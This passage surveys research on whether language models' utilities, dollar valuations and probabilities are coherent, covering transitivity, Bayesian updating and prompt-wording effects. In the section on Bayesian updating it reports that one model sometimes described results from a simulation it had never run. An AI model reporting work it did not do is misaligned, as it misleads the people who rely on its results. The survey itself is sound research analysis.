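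Mazeika and colleagues also tested whether the fitted utilities obey the expected utility formula. They added lotteries, such as even odds of $100 or nothing, to the list of outcomes and fitted a utility to each lottery from the model's choices. Under the formula, the utility of this example should be halfway between the utilities of $100 and nothing. The fitted utilities were closer to the formula's values in larger models.

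When the prompt gave no probabilities, the error also tended to be smaller in models that scored higher on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge (the correlation across models was −0.68). On such questions, a model has to use its own probabilities. For example, the utility of a Democrat winning the 2028 US presidential election should be the average of the utilities of the possible Democratic winners, weighted by how likely the model thinks each one is.

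The last test replaced the "A" or "B" format with open questions, such as which one painting the model would save from a fire at the Isabella Stewart Gardner Museum. The researchers compared each answer with the utilities they had fitted for the possible answers. The largest models named their highest-utility option somewhat over 60% of the time, while Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, did so 36.6% of the time. With five paintings, a random answer would match 20% of the time, so the scale has some predictive power outside the format that produced it. However, it fails to predict more than a third of the largest models' answers, and the test covers only what models say they would do in a hypothetical situation.

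### Disputes over the forced choice

The most disputed result in *Utility Engineering* concerns the value of human lives. The researchers varied the number of lives and the country, then fitted a curve for each country:

$$U(N)=a\ln N+b$$

Two groups have equal utility when their curves reach the same height. Mazeika and colleagues reported that one Japanese life had roughly the same utility for GPT-4o as ten American lives.

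These ratios are sensitive to the fitted values of $a$ and $b$. Suppose both curves have $a=1$ and Japan's $b$ is 2.3 higher. One Japanese life then equals $e^{2.3}$, or about ten, American lives. If the gap in $b$ is half as large, the ratio falls to about three. But if $a$ is also half as large, meaning that the number of lives has less effect on the model's choices, the ratio returns to ten. A slight preference for one country can therefore look like a very large difference in value when the number of lives has little effect on the choices. The hotel study had the same problem when price barely affected a model's choices.

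Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, suspected that the ranking of countries appeared because the model had no neutral answer. They had GPT-4o compare lives in the same 11 countries on two rating scales. On a four-point scale, which forced it to favor one side, GPT-4o favored some countries over others. On a five-point scale with "No preference" in the middle, it chose that option for every pair, so all 11 countries received the same score.

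*Utility Engineering* replies to this kind of objection that a model may deny a preference when asked outright, yet show one across many choices. A forced choice can also register indifference, because a model with no leaning should pick each option about half the time once the order of the options is averaged out. GPT-4o's choices between countries weren't evenly split, so it probably has some leaning. But a tenfold difference in value is hard to reconcile with answering "No preference" every time, unless training has taught the model to answer that way whenever a question compares nationalities. Khan and colleagues averaged ratings rather than computing exchange rates, so their result bears more directly on the ranking of countries than on the ten-to-one figure.

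Mazeika and colleagues argue that models answer "A" regardless of the order of the options mainly when two outcomes are nearly tied. They are responding to another objection, that a model that always answers "A" has no preferences to measure. When GPT-4o was offered $3,000 or a car, it answered "A" in both orders. At $10,000 it chose the money in both orders, and at $1,000 it chose the car in both. Averaging over the two orders records the $3,000 case as a 50–50 tie, and across many models this made the choices fit a utility scale much better.

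The car example supports their reading that the model's habit of picking "A" expresses indifference, but the better fit after averaging is weaker evidence for it. Any habit of picking "A" distorts close comparisons more than easy ones, and averaging removes the distortion whether or not the habit expresses indifference. Averaging also turns a real preference into a tie if the model slightly prefers the car but its habit of picking "A" is stronger.

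A model's answers can also be misread because the prompt asks about observations, not actions. News that rescuers saved a hundred miners also implies that a mine collapsed. A model that likes this news less than news that rescuers saved fifty sailors might be reacting to the collapse, so its answer wouldn't show which group it would save if it could save only one.

Critics also doubt that the utilities are properties of the model rather than of the situation. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) reports that a model's preferences between countries shift with the context in which it is deployed. In the checks in *Utility Engineering*, however, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini produced highly correlated utilities when the researchers translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors, relabelled the options or placed the questions after long passages of software code. But high correlations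 are easy to get when the outcomes range from a kayak to an asteroid strike. Two highly correlated scales can still rank outcomes of similar value differently, and those are the cases where a decision depends on the numbers.

### What cycles show when choices are noisy

The number of cycles in a model's choices is hard to interpret as a test of transitivity. Three pairs with one answer each have eight possible outcomes, two of which are cycles, so random answers give cycles in 25% of triples. The kayak, horse and parrot in the worked example fit the Thurstonian model perfectly, yet single answers about them would form a cycle about 10% of the time.

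When preferences are weaker, the number of cycles barely helps distinguish a fixed ranking from circular preferences. If a model follows a fixed ranking in 60% of its answers to each pair, 24% of triples will be cycles. If its preferences are circular, with each outcome beating the next 60% of the time, 28% will be.

A model's choices can also contain few intransitive triples because the outcomes are easy to rank. In *How AI Systems Think About Education*, Autenrieth (2026) asked GPT-5.1 to compare all 10,296 pairs of 144 teaching scenarios ten times each. A fitted utility scale agreed with 92.79% of the preferences, and 99.78% of sampled triples were transitive. But the scenarios were written in threes, with one following an educational principle, one neutral and one violating the principle, which may have made many of the pairs easy to rank.

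A model that always ranked these kinds in that order and settled every other comparison at random would still be transitive in 97.3% of triples. Cycles could arise only among three scenarios of the same kind, which make up about 11% of triples, and a quarter of those would be cycles. GPT-5.1 did better, at 99.78%, but that is only about 2.5 percentage points above this crude model, compared with about 25 points above the 75% expected from random answers.

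Tests for noisy choices estimate how likely the model is to choose each outcome over each other one, then check whether a transitive process could have produced those probabilities. A single-ranking test checks whether the outcomes can be put in one fixed order so that, in every pair, the model picks the higher-ranked outcome at least half the time. Psychologists call this condition weak stochastic transitivity.

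A random-utility test allows the order to change from one choice to the next, as long as each order is transitive. Every order that puts A above B and B above C also puts A above C, which limits how low the probability of choosing A over C can be:

$$P_{AB}+P_{BC}-P_{AC}\le 1$$

For up to five outcomes, checking this inequality for every triple is enough to show whether the choices fit a random-utility model. Longer lists need further conditions. If A always beats B and B always beats C, the inequality requires that A always beat C. If A beats C only half the time, the choices pass the single-ranking test but fail the random-utility test. If A beats B with probability 0.6, B beats C with probability 0.6, and A beats C with probability 0.4, the choices fail the single-ranking test but pass the random-utility test. Thurstonian choices pass both tests, so a Thurstonian model can't exactly fit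 a language model's choices if they fail either one.

### Direct tests of transitivity

*Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom* (Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober, 2025) applied both tests to ten versions of Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3. It took five sets of gambles from earlier studies of people, including three that the psychologist Amos Tversky used in 1969. Within a set, a higher chance of winning generally came with a smaller prize. One set ranged from a 7/24 chance of $5.00 to an 11/24 chance of $4.00.

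The researchers collected 60,000 choices and computed 600 Bayes factors, each comparing how well a transitive statistical model and an unrestricted one fit the data. Only 11 gave substantial evidence against transitivity. Ten were failures of the random-utility test, and seven came from Llama 3 8B Instruct. All 11 came from versions that Meta had trained further to hold conversations or follow instructions. Six occurred when the prompt gave probabilities as percentages and prizes with a dollar sign, although the gambles were the same in every format.

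This is good evidence that cycles were rare, but weaker evidence that the models had preferences, because Song and colleagues combined the answers from both orders of each pair. A model that always picked whichever gamble came first would score exactly 50% on every pair and so satisfy both conditions.

In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) compared models that reason before answering with models that answer immediately. The questions involved money and moral dilemmas, such as whether to tell a lie that saves a life, and the models could answer "Indifferent". They scored transitivity as the share of triples without a violation, and also tested three other requirements of expected utility theory. Models that reasoned first met the four requirements more often overall.

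Part of that advantage may come from arithmetic. In the two tests that involved mixing lotteries, the prompt told the model to maximize its monetary gain, so those tests measured whether it could follow the instruction. The transitivity test didn't always set a goal, but its score is a raw count and has the usual weaknesses of one. The study also counted a choice that changed with the order of the options as a violation of completeness, the requirement that any two options be comparable. Mazeika and colleagues would count it as indifference.

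Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, asked five models which of two acts was morally worse. They removed sampling noise by reading the probabilities that each model assigned to "1" and "2" before it wrote an answer. Each act violated one of seven principles. For example, a boy sets traps to kill stray cats (physical harm), or a US ambassador jokes in Britain about the stupidity of Americans (disloyalty). Six groups of acts, each presented in two orders to five models, gave 60 sets of 21 comparisons.

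A single ranking fitted 36 of the 60 sets, and only 13 passed the random-utility test. The model followed one ranking with a probability of at least 90% on every pair in eight sets, six of them from GPT-5.2. Reversing the order of the two acts changed the ranking, or the departures from it, in 26 of 30 cases. In one group, the reversal moved physical harm from the worst violation to the second least serious in Grok's ranking.

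These results look far worse than the cycle rates below 1% in *Utility Engineering* partly because the single-ranking test is stricter. Each of the 60 sets contains 35 triples, and a single cycle is enough to fail the test. If each of the 24 failing sets contained only one, cycles would make up 1.1% of all triples. The other 36 sets passed, whereas random choices among seven options would follow a single ranking only 0.24% of the time. Reasoning might have improved the results, but the models ran without it. Most of their preferences were also weak, and a change of order easily reverses weak preferences, so the reversals are compatible with the claim that order effects mark near-ties.

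The more damaging finding is that averaging can hide failures. When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's probabilities over all 12 sets, four of the five models passed both tests and gave nearly the same ranking, with physical harm as the worst violation and disloyalty as the least serious. One of the four, Gemini 2.5 Flash, had failed the random-utility test on every individual set.

Averaging a model's choices over both orders of the options can hide cycles. Suppose that with the options in one order, the model always picks A over B, B over C and C over A, and that reversing the options reverses every choice. The choices form a cycle in each order, but their average is 50% for every pair, which passes both tests as if the model were indifferent. Mazeika and colleagues also averaged over both orders, so their good fits don't show that the choices were transitive in either order alone.

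### Order without magnitudes

Even perfectly transitive choices may give little information about how much better one outcome is than another. Suppose a model always chooses the larger amount when offered any two of $10, $20 and $1,000. Any widely spaced utilities that rise with the amount fit these choices, so the utility gap between $10 and $20 could be larger or smaller than the gap between $20 and $1,000.

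When a language model's choice between two outcomes varies, the Thurstonian model infers the distance between their utilities from how often it varies. These distances, like the penalties in *UtilityBench*, therefore reflect the consistency of the choices more than the size of the preference. The accuracy figures don't verify the distances either, because Mazeika and colleagues and Autenrieth both counted a prediction as correct if it named the outcome that won more often. A scale with the right order but the wrong distances could score just as well.

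The lottery tests are better evidence about distances, since a lottery's place on the scale depends on how far apart its prizes are. The errors in these tests shrink in larger models, which suggests that the fitted distances become more meaningful. But the tests don't validate a figure such as ten American lives for one Japanese life, because that figure also depends on the curve fitted to the number of lives. Other methods of obtaining magnitudes have problems too. Ford and colleagues found that no single utility function could reproduce the dollar values that models gave, and cost ratios inferred from medical decisions depend on the probabilities the model assigns.

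### Whether rationality requires one scale

The usual argument for transitivity is the money pump. Suppose someone prefers a kayak to a horse, the horse to a parrot, and the parrot to the kayak, and will pay a dollar for each swap they like. Starting with the parrot, they pay to swap it for the horse, then the kayak, then the parrot again, so they have spent three dollars and own what they started with.

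Some writers extend this argument to all of expected utility theory, claiming that anyone who doesn't maximize expected utility must be following a dominated strategy, one that some available alternative beats. *There are no coherence theorems* collects statements of this view and denies that any theorem establishes it. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, likewise argue that rational agents don't have to follow expected utility theory. They add that a utility function leaves out the possibility that some values can't be measured against each other.

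Someone with job offers in Paris and Tokyo might have no preference between them, and still have none after the Paris salary rises by $500, even though they would choose the higher Paris salary over the original one. No utilities can represent these preferences, because if the original offers had equal utility, the extra $500 would put Paris ahead.

This person can avoid a money pump by refusing any option that is worse than one they have already given up. Without that rule, they could swap the better Paris job for Tokyo and then Tokyo for the original Paris job, losing $500. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest designing AI systems whose preferences are locally coherent but can't be represented by a utility function.

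Forced choices can't easily distinguish a tie between two options from a model's inability to compare them, because both may come out at 50–50. GPT-4o's choices about the car are an example. If $3,000 and the car were exactly tied, the model should choose the money slightly more often at $3,100, but if it couldn't compare them, the extra $100 might make no difference. The reported tests jumped to $10,000 and down to $1,000, and changes that large would probably settle the choice in either case.

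The philosophical dispute matters little for software that computes expected utilities, because the formula needs every outcome on one scale. If the model's choices don't fit a single scale, the software's recommendation depends partly on how the researchers forced them to fit, even if the model has broken no rule of rationality.

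## Whether directly reported numbers agree with each other

When researchers infer utilities from a model's choices, the estimated distance between two outcomes depends on how often the model's choice between them varies. Asking the model for a dollar amount gives that distance directly. However, two such answers may contradict each other, which is a problem for software that combines them.

### Two questions about the same offers

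Ford and colleagues tested this with flights, apartments and hotel rooms. In each prompt, they described a person's tastes, such as those of a traveller who mainly wants a low fare, and then asked one of two kinds of question. In item questions, they asked for the highest price the person would pay for one item. In comparison questions, they gave two items with their prices and asked how much to add to the second price to make the offers equally good. A positive answer means that the second offer is better, because its price would have to rise to make the two equal.

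To connect the two kinds of answer, the researchers assume that the utility of an offer is the value of the item minus its price. If item $x$ has value $v_x$ and costs $p$, and item $y$ has value $v_y$ and costs $q$, the answer to the comparison question should be

$$r=(v_y-q)-(v_x-p)$$

Suppose a model values one flight at $300 and another at $400, and the flights cost $220 and $360. The $220 flight leaves the traveller $80 better off and the $360 flight leaves them $40 better off, so a direct comparison should put the $360 flight at −$40 relative to the $220 one. If the model answers +$20, the two methods differ by $60, or about 21% of the average price. Software would then book the $220 flight if it used the item values and the $360 flight if it used the comparison.

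This is the item-value check. The path check uses only comparison questions. If a model reports that flight B is $30 better than flight A, and that flight C is $25 better than B, it should report that C is $55 better than A when comparing them directly. A model can rank all the flights without cycles and still fail both checks, because they test the size of each difference as well as its direction.

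Ford and colleagues also tested all the answers together by finding the item values that came closest to reproducing them. The remaining error measures how inconsistent the answers are. For the two flights in the example, the best values are $280 and $420, which make the offers exactly equal and leave each of the three answers off by $20.

### How far the dollar answers disagree

The researchers asked six models the same 300 questions, repeating each question 15 times in separate conversations, which gave 4,500 answers per model. Each of the three domains had three descriptions of a person, which made nine groups of questions, and each group got its own set of item values.

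For five models, the test rejected a single set of values in all nine groups. For Qwen 3.6 27B, it did so in only four. Qwen's answers varied more from call to call, which made real disagreements harder to distinguish from chance, so the fewer rejections don't mean that Qwen was more consistent. Its remaining error for apartments was larger than that of Claude Opus 4.8, which failed the test in every apartment group.

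The table gives the remaining error as a percentage of the average price, then the share of comparisons that failed each check. A reversal is a case where the item values clearly favor one offer and the direct comparison clearly favors the other, beyond what chance would explain.

| Model | Flights | Apartments | Hotels | Path check failed | Item-value check failed | Reversals in item-value check |
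|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4.6% | 1.6% | 19.9% | 68.8% | 85.4% | 12.5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 2.1% | 2.0% | 18.9% | 53.1% | 77.1% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 4.0% | 2.2% | 19.2% | 38.5% | 83.3% | 2.1% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 3.0% | 3.2% | 23.2% | 39.6% | 64.6% | 4.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.9% | 6.1% | 36.0% | 55.2% | 87.5% | 10.4% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 5.0% | 2.8% | 44.9% | 6.2% | 41.7% | 2.1% |

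The hotel errors are much larger, partly because of the design. With only three room types, the researchers had 3 adjustable values to fit 23 answers. For flights they had 19 values for 38 answers, so the fit could absorb more of the disagreement. If the disagreements were random and equally large in both domains, this difference would make the hotel error about 1.3 times the flight error, far less than the actual gap. The hotel offers were also more extreme, since a half-star room could cost $1,000 a night.

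Large disagreements didn't produce the most reversals. Of the 19 reversals across all six models, 12 involved flights, 6 involved apartments and 1 involved a hotel. The hotel offers probably differed so much in quality and price that even a large error left the same offer ahead. Flights were closer in value, so a smaller error could change which flight to book.

The path check failed less often than the item-value check for every model, and it rarely produced a reversal. But small steps can add up to large errors. In a separate test, Ford and colleagues split a single change, such as a longer flight time, into more and more steps. Depending on the model, the total differed from the direct answer by 0.5 to 8.3% of the price with two steps and by 10.5 to 36.2% with sixteen. The test used only four such changes, so the exact figures could easily differ for others. The results are still a reason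 to avoid valuing an option through a long chain of comparisons.

### Why more calls don't help

Averaging repeated answers removes random variation but not a persistent disagreement. Ford and colleagues write the answer from call $i$ as

$$Y_i=m+\delta+\varepsilon_i$$

where $m$ is the answer that the best-fitting values imply, $\delta$ is a persistent discrepancy, and $\varepsilon_i$ is noise that averages to zero. Only the noise shrinks with more calls.

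Suppose the model's answers to the comparison of the two flights average +$20, with a standard deviation of $30. The standard error of the average is about $8 with 15 answers and less than $1 with 1,500. But the item values imply −$40, so more calls only make the disagreement clearer, because the average stays near +$20.

Averaging the two methods doesn't solve the problem either. The midpoint of −$40 and +$20 is −$10, which would favor the cheaper flight. Averaging would be sensible if both methods were equally accurate, but the study can't show whether they are.

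### Other explanations for the disagreement

The study has no human baseline. People also give inconsistent prices when a question changes, so a traveller who answered the same questions might fail the same checks. Ford and colleagues suggest giving both kinds of question to people and models. If people were just as inconsistent, the failures would be a poor reason to ask the traveller instead of the model, but they would still be a problem for software that assumes one set of values.

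Each kind of question also had only one wording, so some of the disagreement may come from these particular prompts rather than from the difference between valuing an item and comparing two offers. The researchers chose the comparison question from five versions because it was clear and produced usable numbers. They made that choice without looking at how consistent the answers were, so they did not pick a wording to make the models fail.

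The assumption about money could matter more. Subtracting the price from the value treats every dollar as equally important, but someone on a tight budget will usually mind losing their last $100 more than their first. Suppose a traveller has $500 to spend, and each halving of their remaining money hurts equally. If they would pay at most $300 for one flight and $400 for the other, they should be indifferent between the first at $220 and the second at $360. Their comparison answer would then be $0 instead of the −$40 expected from subtraction, so they would fail the item-value check without contradicting themselves.

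With $5,000 to spend, the same traveller would answer about −$38, so the assumption causes little error when prices are small relative to the budget. It is riskier for a hotel room at $1,000 a night or an apartment at $3,400 a month. The prompts didn't state a budget in dollars, so it is hard to know how much of the hotel error comes from this assumption. The assumption is a less convincing explanation for the flights, where most of the reversals occurred.

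### Rules that probabilities must follow

Tests of probabilities avoid the problem with money, because the rules of probability hold whatever a person's budget is. The probabilities of an event and its opposite must add up to 1. A conjunction, such as "rain and wind", can't be more likely than rain alone. For any two events,

$$P(A)+P(B)-P(A\text{ and }B)-P(A\text{ or }B)=0$$

Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, tested rules of this kind on GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two versions of Llama 2. They used 24 pairs of events, half about English weather and half about politics and society. All four models broke the rules in the same pattern psychologists had found in people. The errors nearly cancelled in equations with as many plus signs as minus signs, like the one above, and grew as the signs became less balanced.

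One explanation is that models shift each answer towards 50%. Suppose the chance of rain is 20% and the chance of wind without rain is 10%, so the chance of rain or wind is 30%. A model that moves every probability a fifth of the way to 50% reports 26%, 18% and 34%. The two parts then add up to 44%, ten points more than the reported total. The equation above adds two probabilities and subtracts two, so these shifts cancel out.

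The larger models in the study came closer to obeying the rules, and newer ones can do much better, but some systems still have trouble with even the simplest rule. *Beyond Calibration* (Li, He and Li, 2026) tested 480 pairs of questions on Qwen3.8-27B, with reasoning turned off, and on Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities instead of text. One question in each pair asked whether a label applied to a text (for example, that one sentence contradicted another), and the other asked whether it did not.

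The two probabilities should add up to 1. Jev's sum was off by 6.4 percentage points on average, and the sum of Qwen's written probabilities was off by 12.2. When the researchers instead used the probability that Qwen assigned to "yes" as its first word, the average error was 29.3 points, so the result depends heavily on how the probability is obtained. Li and colleagues also cite a comparison with human judges in which GPT-5 followed the rule almost perfectly.

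A harder test is the law of total probability. If $z$ ranges over the possible explanations of some evidence, the probability of an event $X$ must equal its average over those explanations, weighted by how likely each one is:

$$P(X)=\sum_z P(z)\,P(X\mid z)$$

In one problem from *Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026), several newspapers have reported on whether a textile plant will close. The reports and the papers' past records imply a 25.8% chance that one of the papers, the Gazette, is a careful source. The plant has an 11.4% chance of closing if the Gazette is careful and a 37.4% chance if it is careless. The overall chance of closing is therefore 0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374, or 30.7%. Yamin and colleagues base their iterated-expectation test on the same rule.

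Potash asked seven recent models for each of these probabilities in a separate conversation, then compared each direct answer with the probability that the other answers implied. The direct and implied probabilities differed by an average of only 1.5 percentage points for GPT-6.1 Sol and 1.9 for Claude Opus 5.5. Claude Haiku 5.5 did worst, with an average gap equivalent to about 9 points near the middle of the scale.

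All seven models were nearly consistent on simple problems that stated every probability. Inconsistencies were largest when several claims had to be true at once and the prompt described the reliability of the sources only in words. Such prompts are closer to how people describe real decisions, so good results on textbook problems may overstate how consistent the models are in practice.

As with the dollar answers, some of the disagreement persisted when Potash repeated the questions in different words. GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash had the same average gap, but GLM's mostly scattered around zero across the rewordings, so averaging would reduce it. More of Gemini's gap persisted, and its direction varied between problems, so no single correction would remove it.

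Consistency also depends on whether the model can see its earlier answers. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) asked three models for probabilities of related future events, such as a film reaching different ratings. When each question had its own conversation, nearly every model broke nearly every consistency rule in more than half of the scenarios. When the questions shared one conversation, violations fell to 10% of scenarios for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one scenario in 30 for Gemma 4 31B. These counts don't measure the size of the violations, so they are compatible with the small gaps Potash found in newer models.

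Ford and colleagues also used separate conversations, and asking all the questions in one conversation might make the dollar answers agree as well. But such agreement could arise because the model fits its later answers to its first one, even if the first is wrong.

### Updating on new evidence

Bayes' rule specifies how a probability should change when new evidence arrives. For a hypothesis $H$ and evidence $E$,

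$$P(H\mid E)=\frac{P(E\mid H)\,P(H)}{P(E)}$$

Suppose a patient has a 12% chance of a heart defect and takes a test that detects 80% of defects but gives a positive result for 10% of healthy people. A positive result raises the chance of a defect to 0.096 / (0.096 + 0.088), or 52%. If a model reports those three numbers but puts the chance after a positive result at 35%, its answers are inconsistent, whether or not the three numbers are right.

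In *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026) measured how far models' updates depart from those Bayes' rule requires. They tried several ways of having a model take in evidence. Some gave nearly Bayesian updates, while in others the model seemed to follow a learned rule of thumb. Yet the rules of thumb often led to better results on the tasks that used the probabilities.

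Chen and colleagues conclude that the models' underlying beliefs about the world were wrong. Exact calculation can make such errors worse. Suppose a model believes that the heart test gives a false alarm for only 1% of healthy people, when the true figure is 10%. After a positive result, a model using Bayes' rule would raise its estimate from 12% to 92%. A model that raised its estimate only to 60% would contradict its own beliefs but be much closer to the correct 52%.

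By contrast, Filbry and colleagues found that departures from Bayes' rule made results worse. In one of their tasks, a model had to identify an invented protein from up to six experiments. The prompt supplied all the probabilities it needed, and these were correct, so no other method could beat Bayes' rule on average. Without reasoning, every model's final probability for the right protein was at least 30 percentage points lower than that of a program that used the rule.

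The researchers' other task was a game of twenty questions about animals. They computed the Bayesian answer from the models' own judgments, and it again did better. Those judgments were about simple facts, such as whether an animal swims, so they were probably mostly right. Together, the two studies suggest that strict Bayesian updating helps when the inputs are accurate and can hurt when they aren't.

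Reasoning nearly eliminated the gap on the protein task, and Gemma 4 31B matched the Bayesian program. When the researchers made the calculation too complex to solve by formula, Gemini 2.5 Pro identified the need for a simulation but couldn't run one, and sometimes reported results from one it had never run. With access to a programming tool, it wrote and ran the simulation and came close to the correct probabilities.

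But longer reasoning doesn't always make a model more consistent. In Potash's study, the two most consistent models wrote the least, and a model was no more consistent on the versions of a question where it reasoned longer. All seven models did some reasoning, so these results don't contradict the large benefit of turning reasoning on.

*Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) found that larger models followed Bayes' rule more closely, with a correlation of 0.91 between consistency and the logarithm of model size.

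*Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) compared how models and people update probabilities, a comparison that is missing for dollar values. It used a problem about whether a man or a woman was a doctor or a nurse, and checked each final probability against the one implied by the same respondent's earlier answers. GPT-4o and Claude came about as close to Bayes' rule as people did. However, the order of the questions affected the models' final answers more than people's, so the models' consistency depended partly on how the researchers asked.

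### What inconsistency costs a decision-maker

The traditional argument against inconsistent probabilities is the Dutch book, a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. Filbry and colleagues give the example of someone who assigns probabilities of 0.6 and 0.5 to two outcomes, exactly one of which must occur. This person would pay 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if the first outcome happens and 50 cents for a similar ticket on the second, spending $1.10 to receive exactly $1.

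Few people use a language model's probabilities to place bets like these. A more common problem is that the decision depends on which question someone happened to ask. For example, the threshold for the heart defect scan is a probability of 0.091. A model might put the chance of a defect at 0.12 but, in another conversation, put the chance of a healthy heart at 0.93, which leaves only 0.07 for a defect. The patient would get a scan based on the first answer but not the second. The two answers add up to 1.05, and that error of 0.05 is smaller than the average for either system that Li and colleagues tested.

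A program that accepts any statement with a probability above 50% can also accept both a claim and its opposite, or reject both. Qwen's written probabilities would have caused this in 57 of the 480 pairs, and Jev's in 32.

Booking the more expensive of the two flights loses the traveller $40 if the item values are correct, while booking the cheaper one loses $20 if the direct comparison is correct. These losses are small for one trip, but a booking service that always asks the same question would repeat the error for every similar customer.

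Making the numbers consistent may not improve them much. Zhu and Griffiths cite a proof that for any inconsistent set of probabilities, some consistent set is closer to the truth. Suppose a model gives probabilities of 0.6 and 0.5 to two outcomes, exactly one of which must occur. Changing them to 0.55 and 0.45 reduces the total squared error from 0.41 to 0.405 if the first outcome occurs, and from 0.61 to 0.605 if the second does. If the true probability of the first outcome is 0.2, the corrected figure is still 0.35 too high.

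Inconsistency may be more useful as a warning. In Potash's study, each model's direct answers were two to five times as far from the truth when they clearly disagreed with its other answers as when they agreed closely. Part of this is unavoidable, because two numbers that are far apart can't both be right. A large gap also didn't show which number to trust, since the direct answer was usually better for Claude Haiku 5.5 and the answer implied by the other probabilities was usually better for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

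It is unknown whether disagreement gives a similar warning for utilities. Ford and colleagues didn't collect valuations from the people their prompts described, so they couldn't test whether the models' values were most wrong for the flights with the largest disagreements.

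## Whether the numbers survive a change of wording

A model can give different numbers for the same question when the wording changes. Whoever writes the prompt then partly determines the decision, usually without knowing it.

### Changes that should leave a number alone

A test of wording needs two prompts that pose the same decision problem. The simplest case is a paraphrase, such as "How bad would it be to miss this defect?" and "How serious a mistake would missing this defect be?" A reframing describes the same payoffs from another angle, so an operation that 90 of 100 patients survive becomes one that 10 of 100 die from. A change of format alters how the problem or the answer is presented, such as by replacing a scale from 0 to 10 with one from 1 to 5, swapping the order of the options, or writing "likely" instead of "70%".

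None of these changes should affect a probability, a utility or a decision threshold. Mentioning the payoffs shouldn't affect a probability either, because high stakes don't make rain more likely. But if the new prompt adds or removes information, a new answer may be correct. For example, in the hotel study, Llama valued club access less under the shorter description. This isn't instability, because the model had less information about what it was buying.

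*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) requires a paraphrase to keep the same task, content, answer format, scoring method and level of reasoning. By that standard, a new rating scale isn't a paraphrase, so its effect needs a separate test.

### Telling wording effects from noise

Suppose a needless scan counts as a loss of 1, and a model puts the loss from a missed heart defect at 8 under one wording and 12 under another. If the first wording alone produces anything from 7 to 13 when repeated, the difference may be chance. If it produces 8 every time, the wording probably matters. With one answer per wording, the variance across wordings combines both sources:

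$$\sigma^2_{\text{observed}}=\sigma^2_{\text{wording}}+\sigma^2_{\text{noise}}$$

Repeating one prompt gives an estimate of the noise. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) runs one prompt ten times to get this estimate, then tries 30 versions of the prompt with random sampling turned off. It treats refusals as missing data, because a model that always refused would otherwise look perfectly stable.

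Rewording a prompt can change a model's scores far more than repeating it does. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) tested models that watch a robot and score its progress on an instruction. The scores had an average standard deviation of 0.09 when the researchers repeated the instruction and 0.52 when they paraphrased it. Random variation between runs therefore accounts for only about 3% of the variance across paraphrases.

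Models' ratings of text can vary even when the wording stays the same. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025), models rated the same response ten times under the same prompt, and at least one in five ratings differed from the most common one. Researchers who ask each question only once could mistake this variation for an effect of wording.

### Rating scales

In *Change the Number, Change the Answer*, Jo, Kim and Hee (2026) had five models rate the political leaning of news sentences, the sentiment of film reviews and the toxicity of online comments. They used 16 scales that differed in length and in whether they allowed decimals or negative numbers. After converting every score to a range from 0 to 1, they compared scales that differed in only one of these respects. The average score moved by about 0.10, and about 20% of texts moved between the low, middle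 and high thirds of the range.

Rounding explains part of this. If scores are spread evenly, restricting them to three values moves each one by 0.125 on average, close to the average change of 0.146 that Jo and colleagues found when they disallowed decimals on three-point scales. With 21 values, rounding should move scores by about 0.013, but Jo and colleagues found 0.078. Some of that change could be noise, but they didn't repeat prompts to measure it.

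When Jo and colleagues added negative numbers to the toxicity scales, the models' scores changed by more than noise can explain. With decimals allowed, the models put 12 to 22% of comments in the most toxic third of the range on scales without negative numbers, and 47 to 52% on scales centred on zero. The prompts reserved the lowest score for comments with no toxicity, but the models seem to have treated zero as "not toxic" instead. Jo and colleagues cite a 1991 experiment in which people shifted similarly, using the lower half of a scale less often when its labels ran from −5 to 5 instead of 0 to 10.

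The same mistake would distort ratings of harm, which also have a natural zero. Suppose a model rates a needless scan 1 and a missed defect 9 on a scale from 0 to 10. The probability threshold for scanning is then 1/(1 + 9), or 0.10. On a scale from −10 to 10, the model would give the same ratings if it treated 0 as harmless. Software that treats −10 as harmless would convert them to losses of 11 and 19, raising the threshold to 0.37, so a patient with a 12% chance of a defect would no longer get a scan.

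Asking again on the same scale or paraphrasing the rest of the prompt wouldn't fix this error. In the experiment, the scores were almost equally sensitive to the scale with and without detailed scoring guidelines.

### When a judge's scores conflict with its verdicts

Developers often use language models to judge other models' answers. A judge can score each answer separately or pick the better of two, and the two formats should agree on which answer is better. Wang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *TrustJudge*, found that the formats conflicted in 23% of pairs for Llama 3.1 70B, 28% for GPT-4o and 37% for Llama 3.2 3B.

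These figures overstate how often the judges contradict themselves, because they count more than reversals as conflicts. They also count cases where a judge gives two answers the same score and then prefers one of them. On the study's five-point scale, a fifth of random pairs would tie even if the scores were spread evenly. Different scores with a tied verdict count as a conflict too, and the researchers recorded a tie whenever swapping the order of the answers changed the verdict.

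Wang, Song and their colleagues then used a 100-point scale and averaged the possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge assigned to each, which makes ties much rarer. The conflict rate fell to 15% for Llama 3.1 70B but only to 23% for GPT-4o, so the coarse scale accounted for only some of the conflicts.

Close calls also make models look less stable. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, chose pairs of answers that were both good, with average scores of 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10. Two small OpenAI models judged each pair 50 times, and 13.6% of their verdicts differed from the majority verdict for that pair. Some of this may be an order effect, because Yagubyan also randomized the order of the answers.

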